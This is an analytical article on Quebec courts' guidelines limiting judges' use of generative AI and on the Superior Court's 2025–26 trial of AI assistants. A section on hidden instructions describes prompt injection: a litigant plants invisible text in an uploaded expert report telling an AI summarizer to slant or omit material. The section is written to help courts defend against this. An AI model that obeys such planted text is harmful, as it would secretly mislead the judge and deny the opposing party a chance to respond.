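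Eltis's argument supports the courts on delegation but not on the form of their guidelines. She criticizes institutions that substitute ethical principles for law, and insists that any use of AI in the courts should start from legislation. By her standard, Quebec's guidelines set roughly the right limits but are only recommendations, without legal force.

In 2024, the Canadian Judicial Council also sought to prevent judges from delegating decisions to AI, while encouraging safe and appropriate uses of it. Banning delegation therefore does not require Quebec's reluctance about other uses.

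### The comparison with law clerks

Judges already get help with research and drafting from law clerks, usually recent law graduates who work for a judge or a court for a year or two. Clerks look up authorities, write memos and sometimes draft parts of judgments. They are not appointed to decide cases, and the parties rarely learn what they wrote. The justice system accepts this because the judge reviews their work and makes the decision.

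If a judge may use a clerk's draft on those terms, the ban on delegation does not explain why a judge should refuse a draft from software, because the ban only rules out letting the clerk or the software decide. The courts therefore need another argument for section 4, which advises judges not to use AI for any part of the analytical reasons, even when the judge has already settled on them.

The courts have three reasons to limit judges' use of generative AI more strictly than their use of law clerks. A clerk works inside the court and owes it confidentiality, while a consumer chatbot sends the text to a company. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk remembers doing the research and can tell the judge why a case is missing from a memo. A clerk who invented a precedent would also probably lose the job, a consequence a chatbot doesn't face. An institutional tool would mostly solve the confidentiality problem,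 but the other two differences would remain.

One model could also draft for every judge in the province and push them all in the same direction, whereas clerks have different views and each works with only a few judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran suggest that the variety among human judges may be a strength that a language model cannot replicate, at least for now.

Quebec's guidelines leave out clerks, so a judge who never uses a chatbot could still receive a draft that a clerk had a chatbot write. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules for clerks' use of the technology. The Federal Court's 2023 principles cover both judges and clerks, Law360 reported.

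### When opacity matters

A judge has to give reasons so that the parties know why they won or lost and an appeal court can review the decision. If a judge adopted a conclusion from a system that nobody can follow, the published reasons might have little to do with how the system reached it. Eltis says publishing the system's code would not help much, because nobody can follow billions of operations step by step, and matching patterns does not necessarily produce reasoning that anyone can explain. She thinks demands for transparency can even give people a false sense of security.

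Human judges are not transparent either. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. GPT-4o's explanations were sometimes more complete. In the South Dakota versions of the car accident case, a third of its explanations for wrongly avoiding the damages cap mentioned the cap, while none of the 17 judges who made the same choice did. In Wyoming, however, both judges who wrongly avoided the cap gave a reason, a "public policy exception" to the rule. A model's explanation may still not give the true cause of its answer, and Posner and Saran doubt that anyone could know whether it does.

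The courts also deliberately keep part of their own decision-making opaque. Because deliberations are secret, an appeal court reviews a judge's reasons without seeing how the judge arrived at them. This is acceptable because an identifiable judge takes responsibility for the reasons. Much of the objection to opaque software therefore repeats the argument from legitimacy.

Opacity matters most when the output is hard to check. Suppose a judge writes a speech in French and has a tool translate it into English. A judge who reads both languages well can compare the texts line by line, so it makes no difference how the tool produced the translation. A judge with weak English would have to trust the tool or ask a translator. Law360 reported that the Federal Court also planned to rely on human language specialists, who would supervise its test of AI translation of its decisions.

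Quebec's courts let judges use AI to translate their own texts, so in practice they do not treat the software's opacity as decisive. They exclude draft judgments, and the secrecy of deliberation explains this exclusion better, because the draft would leave the court. A bilingual judge could check a translated draft as easily as a translated speech, so opacity cannot be the reason.

Legal analysis is much harder to check than a translation. To be sure that a tool has weighed the evidence properly, the judge has to weigh it again, and by then cognitive anchoring may have pulled the judge towards the tool's answer. The preamble's claim that opacity alone justifies caution is therefore quite convincing for the uses that section 4 advises against, but too broad for translation.

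### What better tools would change

Of the courts' reasons, the argument that AI is incapable of judging is the most vulnerable to technical progress. It is already much weaker for narrow legal questions on settled facts, and new experiments could weaken it further, including for assessing witnesses' credibility. The claim that software has no conscience or moral responsibility is the only part that tests can't refute, but it is mostly a claim about who should decide.

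One reason for the strict limits, the lack of an institutional tool, is meant to be temporary. In their English announcement, the courts say the framework is needed "particularly" in the absence of such a tool. A secure tool would remove much of the concern about confidential data. Easier checking, such as links from each sentence to its source, would reduce the problem of opacity for descriptive work but would help less with legal analysis.

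The argument from legitimacy still holds as tools improve, and it may become more urgent. A judge who has seen a tool give the expected answer 200 times out of 200 will find it hard to keep checking its answers, and the judge's signature could gradually become a formality. The Superior Court of Quebec kept the same limit when it began testing AI. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* states that the project is not meant to automate legal reasoning or replace judges.

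A legislature could try to give software some authority openly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran imagine AI resolving certain low-stakes disputes by applying mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Eltis's warning about two-tier justice applies to this proposal, because small claims and rent disputes often involve people with little money, who could end up with the machine while wealthier litigants kept the judge. In criminal cases, section 11(d) would also be an obstacle. For now, a judge who lets a chatbot decide a case is giving away a power that the law entrusted to the judge personally.

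## The charge that the guidelines only list prohibitions

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with Quebec's courts that only a judge may decide a case, but he criticizes the guidelines they wrote to protect that principle. "I agree with the substance, but I'm very disappointed with the form," he told Canadian Lawyer.

Shniger believes good guidance tells people both how to use something and how not to. He reads Quebec's text as a list of prohibitions and risks, written to discourage judges from using AI at all. He says a judge can only abstain whenever the position is unclear, as the courts expressly recommend, or conclude that nobody could use AI and still comply.

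He does not dispute section 4's advice against uses such as weighing evidence or writing reasons, but he objects to how the courts treat the remaining uses. He argues that limiting AI to purely descriptive summaries wastes its ability to point out inconsistencies. The data rules also rule out most of the material a judge might want help with. They exclude notes on an ongoing case and confidential information, and they let a judge upload a party's document only after a check that the courts never define. "What remains?" he asks. He finds the text confusing about everything except corrections and mechanical mistakes.

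In *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, Vernier (2026) reports that Shniger would have preferred to make training mandatory before judges use generative AI. Vernier describes Shniger's criticism of the guidelines as the first made publicly.

Dmitry Shniger works on legal design, which borrows methods from design to make laws and policies easier for people to use, and he applies it to the public sector. Before moving to Canada, he was an in-house lawyer, a law teacher and a litigator in Russia, according to *Dmitry Shniger*, his profile on the SBA Lawyers website.

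Eight days before Shniger's interview appeared, Lee had welcomed the limits but criticized the courts for not requiring judges to disclose their use of AI. She wants more protection for litigants, whereas Shniger wants more help for judges. Lee also wrote that the judge in the *La Presse* story had used AI, though the news agency The Canadian Press reports this only as a possibility.

But one of Lee's points supports him. She calls the guidelines "a professional restraint applied to a workload problem", and blames governments for leaving the courts short of judges and staff. A tool that might cut four hours of drafting to forty minutes will tempt an overworked judge. The courts advise against using AI for that drafting, so a judge who follows the advice is still overworked.

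### Six tasks

Shniger's charge is easy to test on a judge's ordinary tasks. The results below assume that the judge has a commercial AI tool and has checked, as section 6 requires, that the provider will not train on the judge's inputs.

| Task | What allows it | What stops or limits it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a speech | Section 5.2: language correction | Section 5.3: no identifiable data | Fine, without names |
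| Polishing a draft judgment | Nothing | Sections 5.2 and 6; Annex A, step 5 | Inadvisable |
| Planning the judges' holidays | Section 5.2: incidental administrative tasks | Section 5.3: no identifiable data; Annex A, step 3 | Fine under the guidelines, inadvisable under the annex |
| Chronology of a live case | Section 5.2: chronology of facts the judge has identified | Section 6: no notes on an ongoing case; section 5.3; Annex A, step 5 | Inadvisable on most readings |
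| Summary of a party's expert report | Section 5.2: strictly descriptive summary | Section 5.3: no confidential or identifiable data; section 6: prior check of the document; Annex A, steps 5 to 7 | Possible, but slow |
| Inconsistencies between two witnesses | Nothing | Sections 4.2 and 4.3: credibility; Annex A, step 4 | Very probably forbidden |

**The speech** is the easiest of the six. If it is for a colleague's retirement, a literal reading of section 5.3 requires the judge to replace the colleague's name with a placeholder before using the AI tool. The judge then compares the corrected version with the original. The permission is for "purely linguistic" help, so it covers grammar and phrasing but not a request for better arguments. Even that request might be acceptable, because the courts introduce the five uses in section 5.2 with *notamment*, which marks them as examples.

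The courts exclude draft judgments from the permission to correct texts, advise judges in section 6 not to give them to an AI tool, and ask about them again in the annex. Lee nevertheless writes that the guidelines "permit polishing text a judge has already reasoned out", though this is true only of other texts, such as speeches. The exclusion is easy to miss because it comes in a trailing clause at the end of the first item in section 5.2. Corrections are the one area that Shniger finds clear, so the fact that a lawyer who supports the guidelines still got them wrong is decent evidence for Shniger's complaint about form.

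Section 5.2 allows "certain" incidental administrative tasks that have no link to judicial reasoning, but the courts give no examples. Using AI to plan judges' leave would surely qualify if the judge replaced names with "Judge A" and "Judge B". Step 3 of the annex still rules it out, because administrative tasks aren't on its list of permitted uses.

Section 5.2 is an open list but step 3 of the annex is a closed one, so a judge who relies on the annex will abstain from the omitted use and from any other harmless use that the courts didn't think of, such as asking how a spreadsheet formula works. The annex is optional, but it is the only part of the document laid out for someone with a specific task to do. Trying it on two or three real tasks would have revealed the problem.

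Under section 5.2, the courts allow judges to use AI for a chronology only if the judge has already identified the facts that go into it. The input is then a list of facts about an ongoing case, which looks very much like the notes that section 6 advises judges to keep out of AI tools.

Removing the names would meet the condition on identifiable data, but the list would still be a note. There is a reasonable argument the other way, because Quebec's courts say in section 1 that the precautions depend on how sensitive the content is and what guarantees the tool offers, whatever form the information takes. A list of dates and events without names may not be sensitive. But a judge who is only fairly sure of this argument is still in doubt, and the advice is to abstain when in doubt.

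The judge loses little in this case, because a spreadsheet can put dates in order without AI. A language model would be more useful for finding the dates in several hundred pages of correspondence. The permission for chronologies does not cover this use, although it could count as locating information in a closed source.

Section 5.2 allows a judge to use generative AI for a strictly descriptive summary of a document, such as an engineer's report on a cracked foundation filed by the homeowner. Before asking for the summary, the judge has to remove the names, the address and anything else that identifies someone, make sure no law or court order protects the contents, and check the file for hidden instructions. Afterwards, the judge has to verify the whole summary against the report.

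The judge therefore reads the report once to redact it and largely again to check the summary. Under step 7 of the annex, the judge should also form an analysis before consulting the tool, which would be hard to do without reading the report properly. By the time the summary exists, the judge hardly needs it to understand the evidence. It could still serve as a reminder, or as material for the descriptive part of a judgment. A medical report would be much harder to redact, since details about the patient's health and history appear in nearly every paragraph.

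Judges often assess credibility by comparing what witnesses said, so searching two witnesses' testimony for contradictions comes very close to the assessment that section 4.2 advises against. Section 4.3 forbids a use whose effect is to assess credibility, and a list of contradictions could easily have that effect. But neither section mentions consistency. The courts mention it only in step 4 of the optional annex, which says that using the tool to evaluate "credibility or consistency" is not recommended. This is their clearest statement on the search for contradictions, the use that Shniger values most.

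A judge could make a narrower request, for instance asking the tool to find every passage where either witness mentions the time, and then compare the passages without the tool's help. Even this would require a written transcript without names, because the courts also advise against uploading recordings or the judge's own notes.

### What survives the conditions

The two tasks that pass easily don't involve a case. All four that involve an active case file run into serious difficulties. For the chronology and the expert report, which section 5.2 allows, the difficulties come from the conditions.

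Shniger is wrong if he means that the courts wrote only prohibitions, because the guidelines list five permitted uses. Judges can also use AI for work unconnected with any current case, which gives them a third option besides abstaining and giving up. He is much closer to the truth about current cases, which are a judge's main work, because the guidelines permit several uses for them in one section and make those uses impractical in the next.

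His question about what remains also has a fairly good answer, since judges can still get help with speeches, letters, training material and office administration. They can probably also search public legal texts that name nobody. For example, a judge could give a tool the Civil Code and ask which articles deal with hidden defects in a house, then read those articles in the official version. The code is a closed source in the courts' sense, and it contains no confidential or identifiable data. The annex is again more restrictive, because its first step is to check whether the task even indirectly concerns legal reasoning, and looking for the applicable article probably does.

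### Confidentiality and outside tools

The guidelines explicitly prohibit judges from putting confidential data into AI, since the absence of such data is one of the five conditions that the courts call imperative in section 5.3. Canadian Lawyer therefore understates Shniger's argument when it reports that the guidelines contain no explicit prohibition but that he thinks they will have that effect.

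Most commercial chatbots send the text a user enters to the provider's servers. The provider's employees or contractors may be able to read a stored copy, a hacker may steal it, and a court in another country may order the provider to hand it over. Checking the training settings, as section 6 requires, does not prevent any of these.

A judge with a personal subscription accepts the provider's standard terms, which the provider can change. A court negotiating for all its judges could insist on terms for where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps them and who may see them. Those terms would be much of what an institutional tool adds, even if it used the same model as the public.

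Removing names from a document doesn't reliably hide which case a judge is working on. Suppose a judge removes every name from a supply contract and asks a chatbot whether the clause on late delivery has any exceptions. The account may be in the judge's name, and court schedules are generally public, so someone with access to the conversation could often identify the case. They would also learn from the question that the judge was considering exceptions to that clause, which can reveal more about the deliberation than the contract does.

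The line Shniger finds most telling is at step 5 of the annex, where Quebec's courts write that in practice very little data relating to deliberation falls outside the protected categories. Shniger's paraphrase refers to material that relates to judges' decisions, which is somewhat broader. A contract that a party filed in open court relates to the decision, but on its own it is not part of the judge's deliberation.

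### Whether public exhibits escape the ban

A judge might think a public exhibit is safe to upload because it is not deliberation material, and section 6 seems to support that view. An ordinary exhibit in an open file is neither a draft judgment nor a note, and it is not protected information unless a statute or court order covers it. The judge would still have to check the file before uploading it, but the three categories would not prohibit the upload.

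The condition in section 5.3 against identifiable data is the obstacle because, read literally, it covers public information too. Invoices, leases and emails, for example, identify customers, tenants and senders. So although the rules on secrecy do not apply to a public exhibit, the rule on identification still does unless the judge redacts the exhibit.

The courts do not define "identifiable", so it is unclear how much to redact. Names and addresses must count, but other details can also identify people. A report that describes the only heart surgeon in a small town identifies the surgeon without a name, and a search engine can match an unusual accident to a news story in seconds. It is also unclear whether the word covers companies. If it does, a judge could not upload a published annual report that was an exhibit in a shareholder dispute, although anyone else could give the same report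 to a chatbot.

The annex makes this harder to notice. Step 5 covers drafts, notes and protected information, and no other step mentions identifiable data. A judge with an unredacted public lease could answer every question correctly and still breach an imperative condition. The annex is looser than the guidelines here but stricter on administrative tasks, so a judge who relies on it alone could also rule out uses that the guidelines allow.

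Reading the condition literally is safer for now, even though it makes the permission to summarize documents much less useful. A more lenient reading is defensible, because the condition is probably meant to protect people from exposure, and uploading a lease that anyone can consult at the courthouse exposes the tenant very little. But only a few people might consult the paper file, and uploading it puts a copy on a company's servers, where people in a lawsuit did not choose to have their affairs.

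### Hidden instructions

The rule on documents from parties and third parties has a different purpose, which is to guard against the effect a document could have on the tool.

A language model receives the judge's request and the uploaded document as one run of text. Developers have trained models to follow the user and treat the document as material to work on, but this training isn't perfectly reliable. If a sentence in the document is worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. For example, the engineer's report on the foundation could include an instruction for any AI system to describe the engineer's method as generally accepted and leave out the section on the method's limits.

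White lettering is the simplest way to hide an instruction to an AI tool from human readers, but the instruction can also be in tiny type, behind an image, or in a comment or description field that doesn't appear on the printed page. Quebec's courts refer to hidden "information" as well as hidden instructions, and information can be hidden without bad intent. A word-processor file may still contain a sentence that a lawyer deleted with change tracking on. A tool that reads the whole file could include that sentence in its summary, and the judge would learn something the lawyer never meant to file.

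Hidden text is a particular concern for courts because the parties who supply their documents have a motive to influence the judge. A company that summarizes its own meeting notes faces little such risk. A party to a lawsuit can add a line of white text in a few seconds, and the other side receives the same file but has no reason to search it for invisible text. If the trick worked, that party could influence the judge without its opponent having a chance to respond. The courts give no example of anyone in Quebec having tried it.

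Verification might not catch this omission. A judge who checks each sentence of the summary against the report will find them all accurate. To notice that the section on the method's limits is missing, the judge has to go through the report and look for what the summary left out. Section 5.3 requires judges to verify all generated content, but a judge following that rule can easily forget to check for content the tool omitted.

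The courts have good reason to require a check before a file is uploaded, but Shniger is right that they don't explain what the check involves. The courts also say in section 7 that judges need no specialized technical expertise, though finding an instruction in a file's hidden fields may well require some.

The guidelines could have included some practical advice in a few lines. A judge could copy the whole document into a plain-text file, where white lettering becomes visible, and compare it with the original. Printing the document and scanning it again would remove comments, hidden fields and most invisible text. The court's technical staff could run such checks on every file before a judge saw it. None of these methods is perfect, but they would at least give the judge something to do. An instruction in ordinary type on page 212 of an appendix, for example, would survive the printing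 and scanning.

Another sentence in section 6 makes the problem worse by requiring judges, for every permitted use, to control the nature, scope and reliability of the information given to the tool. This makes sense for a judge's own text, but the parties often dispute the reliability of an expert report, and the judge can't settle that dispute before asking for a neutral summary. Although they don't say so, the courts presumably mean that the file must be authentic and free of tampering.

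### The courts' answer

The courts wrote the guidelines before Shniger criticized them, so any reply to him has to be drawn from the text. The text more or less supports his claim that the courts wanted to discourage judges from using generative AI. The preamble states that the guidelines do not encourage adoption and that they strictly limit the permitted uses. In the annex, each of the nine decision points (step 5 has two) has an answer that leads to advice not to proceed. Only a judge who gets through all nine reaches a different result, and a final reminder to abstain when in doubt appears directly below it.

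But the courts also aimed to help judges use generative AI appropriately, according to Carolino's summary of the press release. The document is weaker by that measure. It contains some practical instructions: go back to the source, think before opening the tool, and keep a record of that thinking. It has no worked examples and no sample of an acceptable request. A page showing what a judge may do with a speech, a lease or an expert report would have answered much of Shniger's objection without changing any of the rules.

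The guidelines' second stated aim, to help the public understand what judges may do, partly excuses presenting them as a list of limits. Litigants mostly want to know that software will not decide their case, and firm limits reassure them of that better than a manual would.

The courts promise periodic training that judges can decline, while Shniger would require training before judges use generative AI. His proposal has advantages, because a trained judge would be better at spotting hallucinations, resisting the influence of a first answer and checking files for hidden text.

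Shniger's rule would also be stricter than the guidelines at first. A judge may use a chatbot today to correct a speech, but under the rule would have to take a course first. Someone would also have to enforce the rule, whereas the courts have issued recommendations. And training would not solve the problem behind most of the failures among the six tasks, which is that judges have no secure place to put notes on a live case.

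Training only judges would also miss their clerks, who are usually recent graduates. Carolino describes a survey of more than 400 recent law graduates, in which over half used AI for essential or regular parts of their work. Only 16% did not use it at all in their current job.

**The missing tool.** The courts' best reply is that they had no secure tool to offer. Detailed instructions for putting case files into commercial chatbots would have been worse than none. Vernier thinks the lack of a tool puts the whole debate in perspective, and it does account for much of the caution about data. (The Superior Court has tried out AI assistants in the Quebec justice ministry's Microsoft 365 environment, as the Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) describes.)

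The guidelines' wording only partly supports this reply. The courts tie two of the data rules to present conditions. The check of the training settings applies while no institutional tool exists, and the advice against uploading recordings applies until an evaluation takes place. The courts set no such limit on the advice against entering draft judgments and notes, or on the condition on confidential and identifiable data. Both apply to any AI tool, including a secure one.

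This is why the promised revision matters to Shniger's complaint. In section 7, the courts list the arrival of secure institutional systems among the reasons to review the guidelines, but set no date for the review. If a court authorized a secure tool and left the guidelines unchanged, its judges would still read that they should not put their notes into it.

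## The Superior Court's trial of AI tools with 22 judges

The Superior Court tested its own AI tools before its chief justice signed the guidelines. From 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, 22 of its judges used nine assistants the court had designed for them. The court concluded in its *Evaluation Report*, published in April 2026, that AI can work in a courthouse as long as there are strict rules, training and supervision. The trial is Quebec's main evidence for supervised use, the view that courts should give judges vetted tools with built-in limits rather than leave them to find their own.

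Some judges were already using ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and similar products. Of the 13 participants who answered the main survey at the start of the trial, 12 had used AI before and four used it regularly. These judges had volunteered for an AI project, though, so their answers can't show how common AI use was among the court's roughly 200 judges.

According to the Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives liées à l'intelligence artificielle (l'IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*, a directory from a committee that helps Canadian courts modernize, the court ran the trial because it wanted to offer judges a proper alternative to the many AI tools that were free and easy to use but risky and unsuited to judicial work. This practical argument is fairly strong, because a court that only warns its judges about consumer chatbots doesn't stop them from having one on their phones and doesn't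 learn what they do with it.

### The September 2025 framework

The Superior Court of Quebec published its rules for the trial in September 2025. Judges could ask the tools for help with language and terminology, translations, references in statutes and internal documents, and technical support. They could not use them to help make decisions, draft any part of a judgment, interpret texts, summarize long texts or give legal opinions. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) listed draft judgments among the permitted uses, but the rules expressly excluded them.

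Judges had to take training before they started, verify everything the tools produced, and anonymize any personal, confidential or sensitive information. The court strongly discouraged them from using AI outside the trial, partly because other tools could "potentially usurp the judicial function". *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports that the framework had no formal disciplinary mechanism, so it depended on the judges' cooperation, much as the guidelines do.

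Chief Justice Paquette's office ran the trial. The framework and the guidelines both leave every decision to the judge, but the framework is considerably more positive about AI. In it, the court wrote that AI could make many repetitive or technical tasks much more efficient, and that it wanted to balance innovation with prudence. In the guidelines a year later, the four courts were careful not to encourage anyone to use AI.

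### Nine tools with narrow jobs

The court built the tools in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making specialized chatbots. Judges used them inside Teams, the messaging and meeting software they already had. Four of the tools each held the full text of one statute. A judge could ask about a subject, and the tool would return the relevant articles word for word.

The Blue Book tool did the same for an internal family law guide that only judges may use. The citation tool corrected the form of references according to the court's research guide, and the IT tool gave step-by-step help with software. The writing assistant and the translator had no documents of their own and worked on the text the judge pasted in.

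The court turned off web browsing, limited how much text the tools could take in or produce at once, and instructed them to decline requests the framework excluded. The model receives these instructions as text before the judge's question. The court acknowledges that a determined user can get around the instructions, and it also relied on training and professional duty for protection.

The court also writes that it blocked every tool's access to the underlying model's general knowledge. That can't be literally true of the writing assistant and the translator, because an appendix to the same report lists them as running on the general language model, and no model can translate without what it learned in training. The two tools that judges used most therefore lacked the strongest safeguard against hallucinations, which is making a tool quote from a fixed document. However, judges already had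 the original text and could compare it with the output.

The table gives the court's figures for how much judges used each tool and how it scored in the court's own tests.

| Tool | Sessions | Change in use | Test score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | 479 | +565% | 9.3 |
| Translator | 154 | +267% | 9.8 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | +49% | 8.9 |
| Civil Code | 54 | +116% | 9.0 |
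| IT technician | 40 | +25% | 8.6 |
| Blue Book (family law) | 38 | +36% | 7.0 |
| Citation tool | 33 | +74% | 8.8 |
| Criminal Code | 17 | −15% | 7.8 |
| Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act | 11 | −45% | 9.0 |

### Choosing and grouping the judges

Forty-two judges volunteered. The court sorted them by area of law, region and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random from those categories. This gave it a reasonable spread of criminal, civil and family judges from different districts, but could not correct for all 42 having volunteered. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, only one described their comfort with technology as fairly low.

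The court then formed three groups. Group A had the tools throughout, group B lost them before the end, and group C got them late. The court borrowed this design from "stepped-wedge" trials in health research, which introduce a treatment to different groups at different dates so that the people still waiting can serve as a comparison. But the court gives no dates for when group B lost access or group C gained it, and it did not measure how the waiting judges worked. The comparison therefore relies on the final survey answers of six or seven people in each group.

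The court had also planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual follow-up already took so much work. The reason is slightly odd, since judges without the tools would not have needed help using them. A short questionnaire to the 20 remaining volunteers would have shown whether workloads or opinions about AI had changed that winter even among judges without the tools.

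The weekly meetings were a large part of the trial. Staff explained the risks of AI and demonstrated uses, and the judges shared their experiences. Some unplanned uses came out of these meetings, such as turning a text into slides, building tables of legal extracts with references, and sending the IT tool a screenshot of an error.

Judges also had the tools transcribe scanned handwritten notes, which the court says saved them considerable time. The court does not say what the notes were about. The guidelines now advise judges not to enter notes on an ongoing case. Under the trial's rules, a judge would already have had to check that a handwritten page contained nothing personal or confidential before scanning it, which is harder than deleting names from a typed text.

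### Mostly an editor and a translator

The judges had nine tools to choose from and held 893 sessions, or about three per judge per week. They used the writing assistant in more than half of the sessions (479), and it and the translator together accounted for 71% of the total. The five tools that quoted statutes or the Blue Book accounted for 187 sessions.

Editing and translation are further from the power to decide than legal analysis is, but how much further depends on what the judges were editing. In the final survey, 17 of 19 judges said they had used the tools to revise or rephrase text, which the Superior Court of Québec describes as preparatory. The framework excluded generating a draft judgment, but it did not expressly forbid judges from using the tools to rephrase paragraphs they had already written for one. The court could not check whether any did, because each judge's conversations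 were visible only to that judge.

The court overstates the growth in use of the tools. It writes that users' interest in every tool grew during the trial, and takes this as a sign that the judges were not just trying out a novelty. In its own table, however, use of the Criminal Code tool fell by 15% and use of the bankruptcy tool fell by 45%. The court also names the translator as the fastest-growing tool, although use of the writing assistant grew about twice as fast.

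The two declines may mean little, since they involve 28 sessions in all and few judges need bankruptcy law in a given week. The increases are also hard to interpret. The court doesn't say which periods it compared, and the arrival of group C would have raised the totals even if nobody's habits had changed.

The Superior Court of Québec's short public summary contains a similar error. It reports average engagement, the share of sessions in which the user responded, as 94%, but that is the figure for the writing assistant and for the translator. Weighted by sessions, the average across all nine tools is about 91%, and engagement with the Criminal Code tool was 41%.

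Six of the 19 judges (32%) reported using the tools to summarize texts or documents, although the court had configured them to decline long summaries. The judges may have summarized short texts, which the settings allowed. Some may also have counted the tables of legal extracts as summaries, or split a long document into pieces. The court did not comment on the figure, but it should have, because nearly a third of the participants reported a use that came close to one of the project's few firm limits.

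### The judges' opinions

Sixteen of the 19 respondents (84%) said the tools helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 14 found the answers reliable enough for preparatory use. Twelve (63%) recommended giving the tools to all the court's judges, and another three wanted a gradual expansion to more volunteers.

However, only nine participants agreed that the tools were useful for their preparatory and repetitive tasks, the work the court had built them for. Five thought the rules for using them were inadequate. Some complained that the settings were too restrictive for research and writing, so at least part of this dissatisfaction probably came from judges who wanted the tools to do more.

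The evidence on efficiency also comes from the judges' own impressions. In a survey after two months, 5 of 17 judges reported significant time savings and 8 reported moderate ones, yet 65% said their workload had stayed the same. These results can both be true, since a judge who saves ten minutes on a letter will spend them on the next file. The Superior Court of Québec did not compare how long tasks took with and without a tool, or measure the time spent checking the tools' output.

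Nine judges (47%) said the answers needed significant verification before use, and four disagreed. The framework required all of them to verify everything. The four who disagreed may have found verification quick, particularly if they mostly used the translator, or they may have done little of it. The survey doesn't show whether the tools were reliable or the judges just trusted them. Some participants worried that relying on the tools would make them less vigilant. Four judges (21%) said the tools had sometimes led them in a wrong or misleading direction.

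The judges also had early access to the CAIJ Companion, an AI research assistant from the Centre d'accès à l'information juridique, a legal information centre. Of the 17 judges in the two-month survey, 71% found it more reliable for legal research than the court's tools, and the same share preferred it for that purpose. This is not very surprising, because the court's research tools only reproduced the text of four statutes and one internal guide. The results suggest that a court that wants its judges to stop using outside products has to offer something about as good.

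#### What happened when the court took the tools away

Every member of group A called the experience positive, as did five of the six in group C. In group B, whose members lost access early, only one of six did. The court concludes that continuous access is the "decisive factor" in satisfaction and that the starting date does not matter.

Six people are a small basis for that conclusion. Group B may have included more judges who were sceptical from the start, or its members may have been annoyed. Only two of the six noticed a gap in their work after the tools were withdrawn. The Superior Court of Québec infers that the judges had not yet had time to become dependent on the tools, but they may instead have liked the tools without needing them.

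Three of the six judges in group B did not agree that AI was compatible with the judicial function, even under clear rules, while everyone in the other two groups did. Losing access to a translator is a poor reason to doubt that compatibility, so either the groups differed to begin with or the answers partly reflected how the judges felt about the trial. All seven members of group A gave the tools 10 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend them, but, oddly, only five recommended without reservation that the project continue.

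### The tests and the invented first name

The project team also tested each tool on ten questions or texts. The translator did best. It scored full marks for fidelity to the meaning on every text and lost points mostly for inconsistent terminology. The writing assistant was slightly weaker, particularly on syntax and technical vocabulary.

All five tools that quoted legal texts reproduced the expected passages word for word every time, but they lost points for omissions. The Criminal Code tool answered only half its questions completely, with scores from 3 to 9 out of 10, and the Blue Book tool answered only 40% of its questions completely. A judge who gets three accurately quoted articles may not realize that a fourth contains an exception.

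The citation tool had the opposite problem. It corrected nine references perfectly, but in the tenth, to a journal article, it supplied a first name for the author that it had made up. The graders gave that answer zero. The name almost certainly came from the underlying model, since the tool's only document was a guide to formatting references. Blocking the model's general knowledge evidently did not stop it from filling a gap with something plausible. (Nine tens and a zero average 9.0, incidentally, and the court reports 8.8.)

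A wrong first name is a worrying error here, even though it would do little harm in a judgment. The judge had asked only for help with the form of a reference, and few people would think to check whether the content had changed when the reference came back looking tidier.

The Superior Court of Québec concedes that the questions were idealized and that staff graded the answers by the subjective expectations of whoever wrote the questions. Staff could also give a tool a second prompt when its first answer was incomplete. The sample of ten texts was also small. The service that runs Canada's federal courts tested translation software more convincingly in 2024, according to the Comité d’action. Its legal linguists used a common scoring grid to grade three commercial products on 62 actual decisions from 13 areas of law.

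#### Fewer than ten hallucinations

The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all the sessions and tests, and it calls the problem "marginal and contained" compared with 893 sessions. Mach's survey repeats the comparison. But nobody checked those sessions for errors, and nobody could have, because only the judge concerned could see them. The count is a minimum, like Courtready's count of invented cases, since it includes only the hallucinations that testers found or that a judge noticed and reported.

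The true number may still be low, because rephrasing a paragraph or quoting an article leaves less room for invention than answering an open question about case law, and the court had kept open questions out of the trial. That is a good argument for narrow tools, but it doesn't show that judges could rely on a tool with broader uses. The court itself recommends loosening the settings of the writing tools while reducing hallucinations in the research tools.

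The user ratings add almost no information. The citation tool had a 90.9% approval rate, but the court does not say how many people rated it, and ten favourable ratings out of eleven would produce the same figure.

### No measure of the effect on decisions

The framework's central rule was that AI must not influence a judge's decision. The court calls its results on this point reassuring, because 84% of respondents said the tools were useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment, and nobody reported that AI had influenced a decision.

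People are bad at recognizing influences of this kind. The defendant's character swayed the federal judges in the war crimes experiment, but they never mentioned it in their reasons. Cognitive anchoring works the same way, so a judge whose view shifted after reading a tool's output might sincerely report that it had not. The survey statement also combined two claims, usefulness and autonomy, so a judge who agreed with only one had no clear way to answer.

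The Superior Court of Québec acknowledges most of these limits at the end of its report. It lists the small sample, the use of volunteers, the short duration and the lack of a strict control group, and it accepts that the platform's data can't capture any effect on the quality of decisions. It recommends following judges over a longer period to look for over-reliance and reduced vigilance. Earlier in the report, the court writes more confidently that the project "has shown" that using AI in preparatory work is feasible and relevant.

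It is fair to call the trial "feasible", because a court with no AI specialists gave 22 judges restricted tools, and most of them used the tools several times a week and wanted to keep them. The evidence that the tools saved time is decent but rests on the judges' impressions. The trial provides almost no evidence on whether AI changed how any judge decided a case. Its design considerably reduced the risk of AI influencing decisions by keeping the tools out of analysis, which is probably a better reason for confidence than the survey.

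### Why there is still no authorized tool

About five months after this favourable report, Quebec's courts wrote that no institutional tool was available. This does not quite contradict the report, because the nine assistants were authorized for only 22 judges of one court for 14 weeks. Still, the Superior Court could have made them permanent for its own judges, as most participants wanted. Two problems in the evaluation report help explain why it had not done so by September.

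In the 2025 framework, the Superior Court of Québec promised that all data would be "hosted exclusively in Canada". It later admitted that it could not guarantee that all processing would take place there. A cloud provider can store a conversation in one country but send the text to a data centre in another, where a model produces the answer. A foreign authority may be able to demand the text there.

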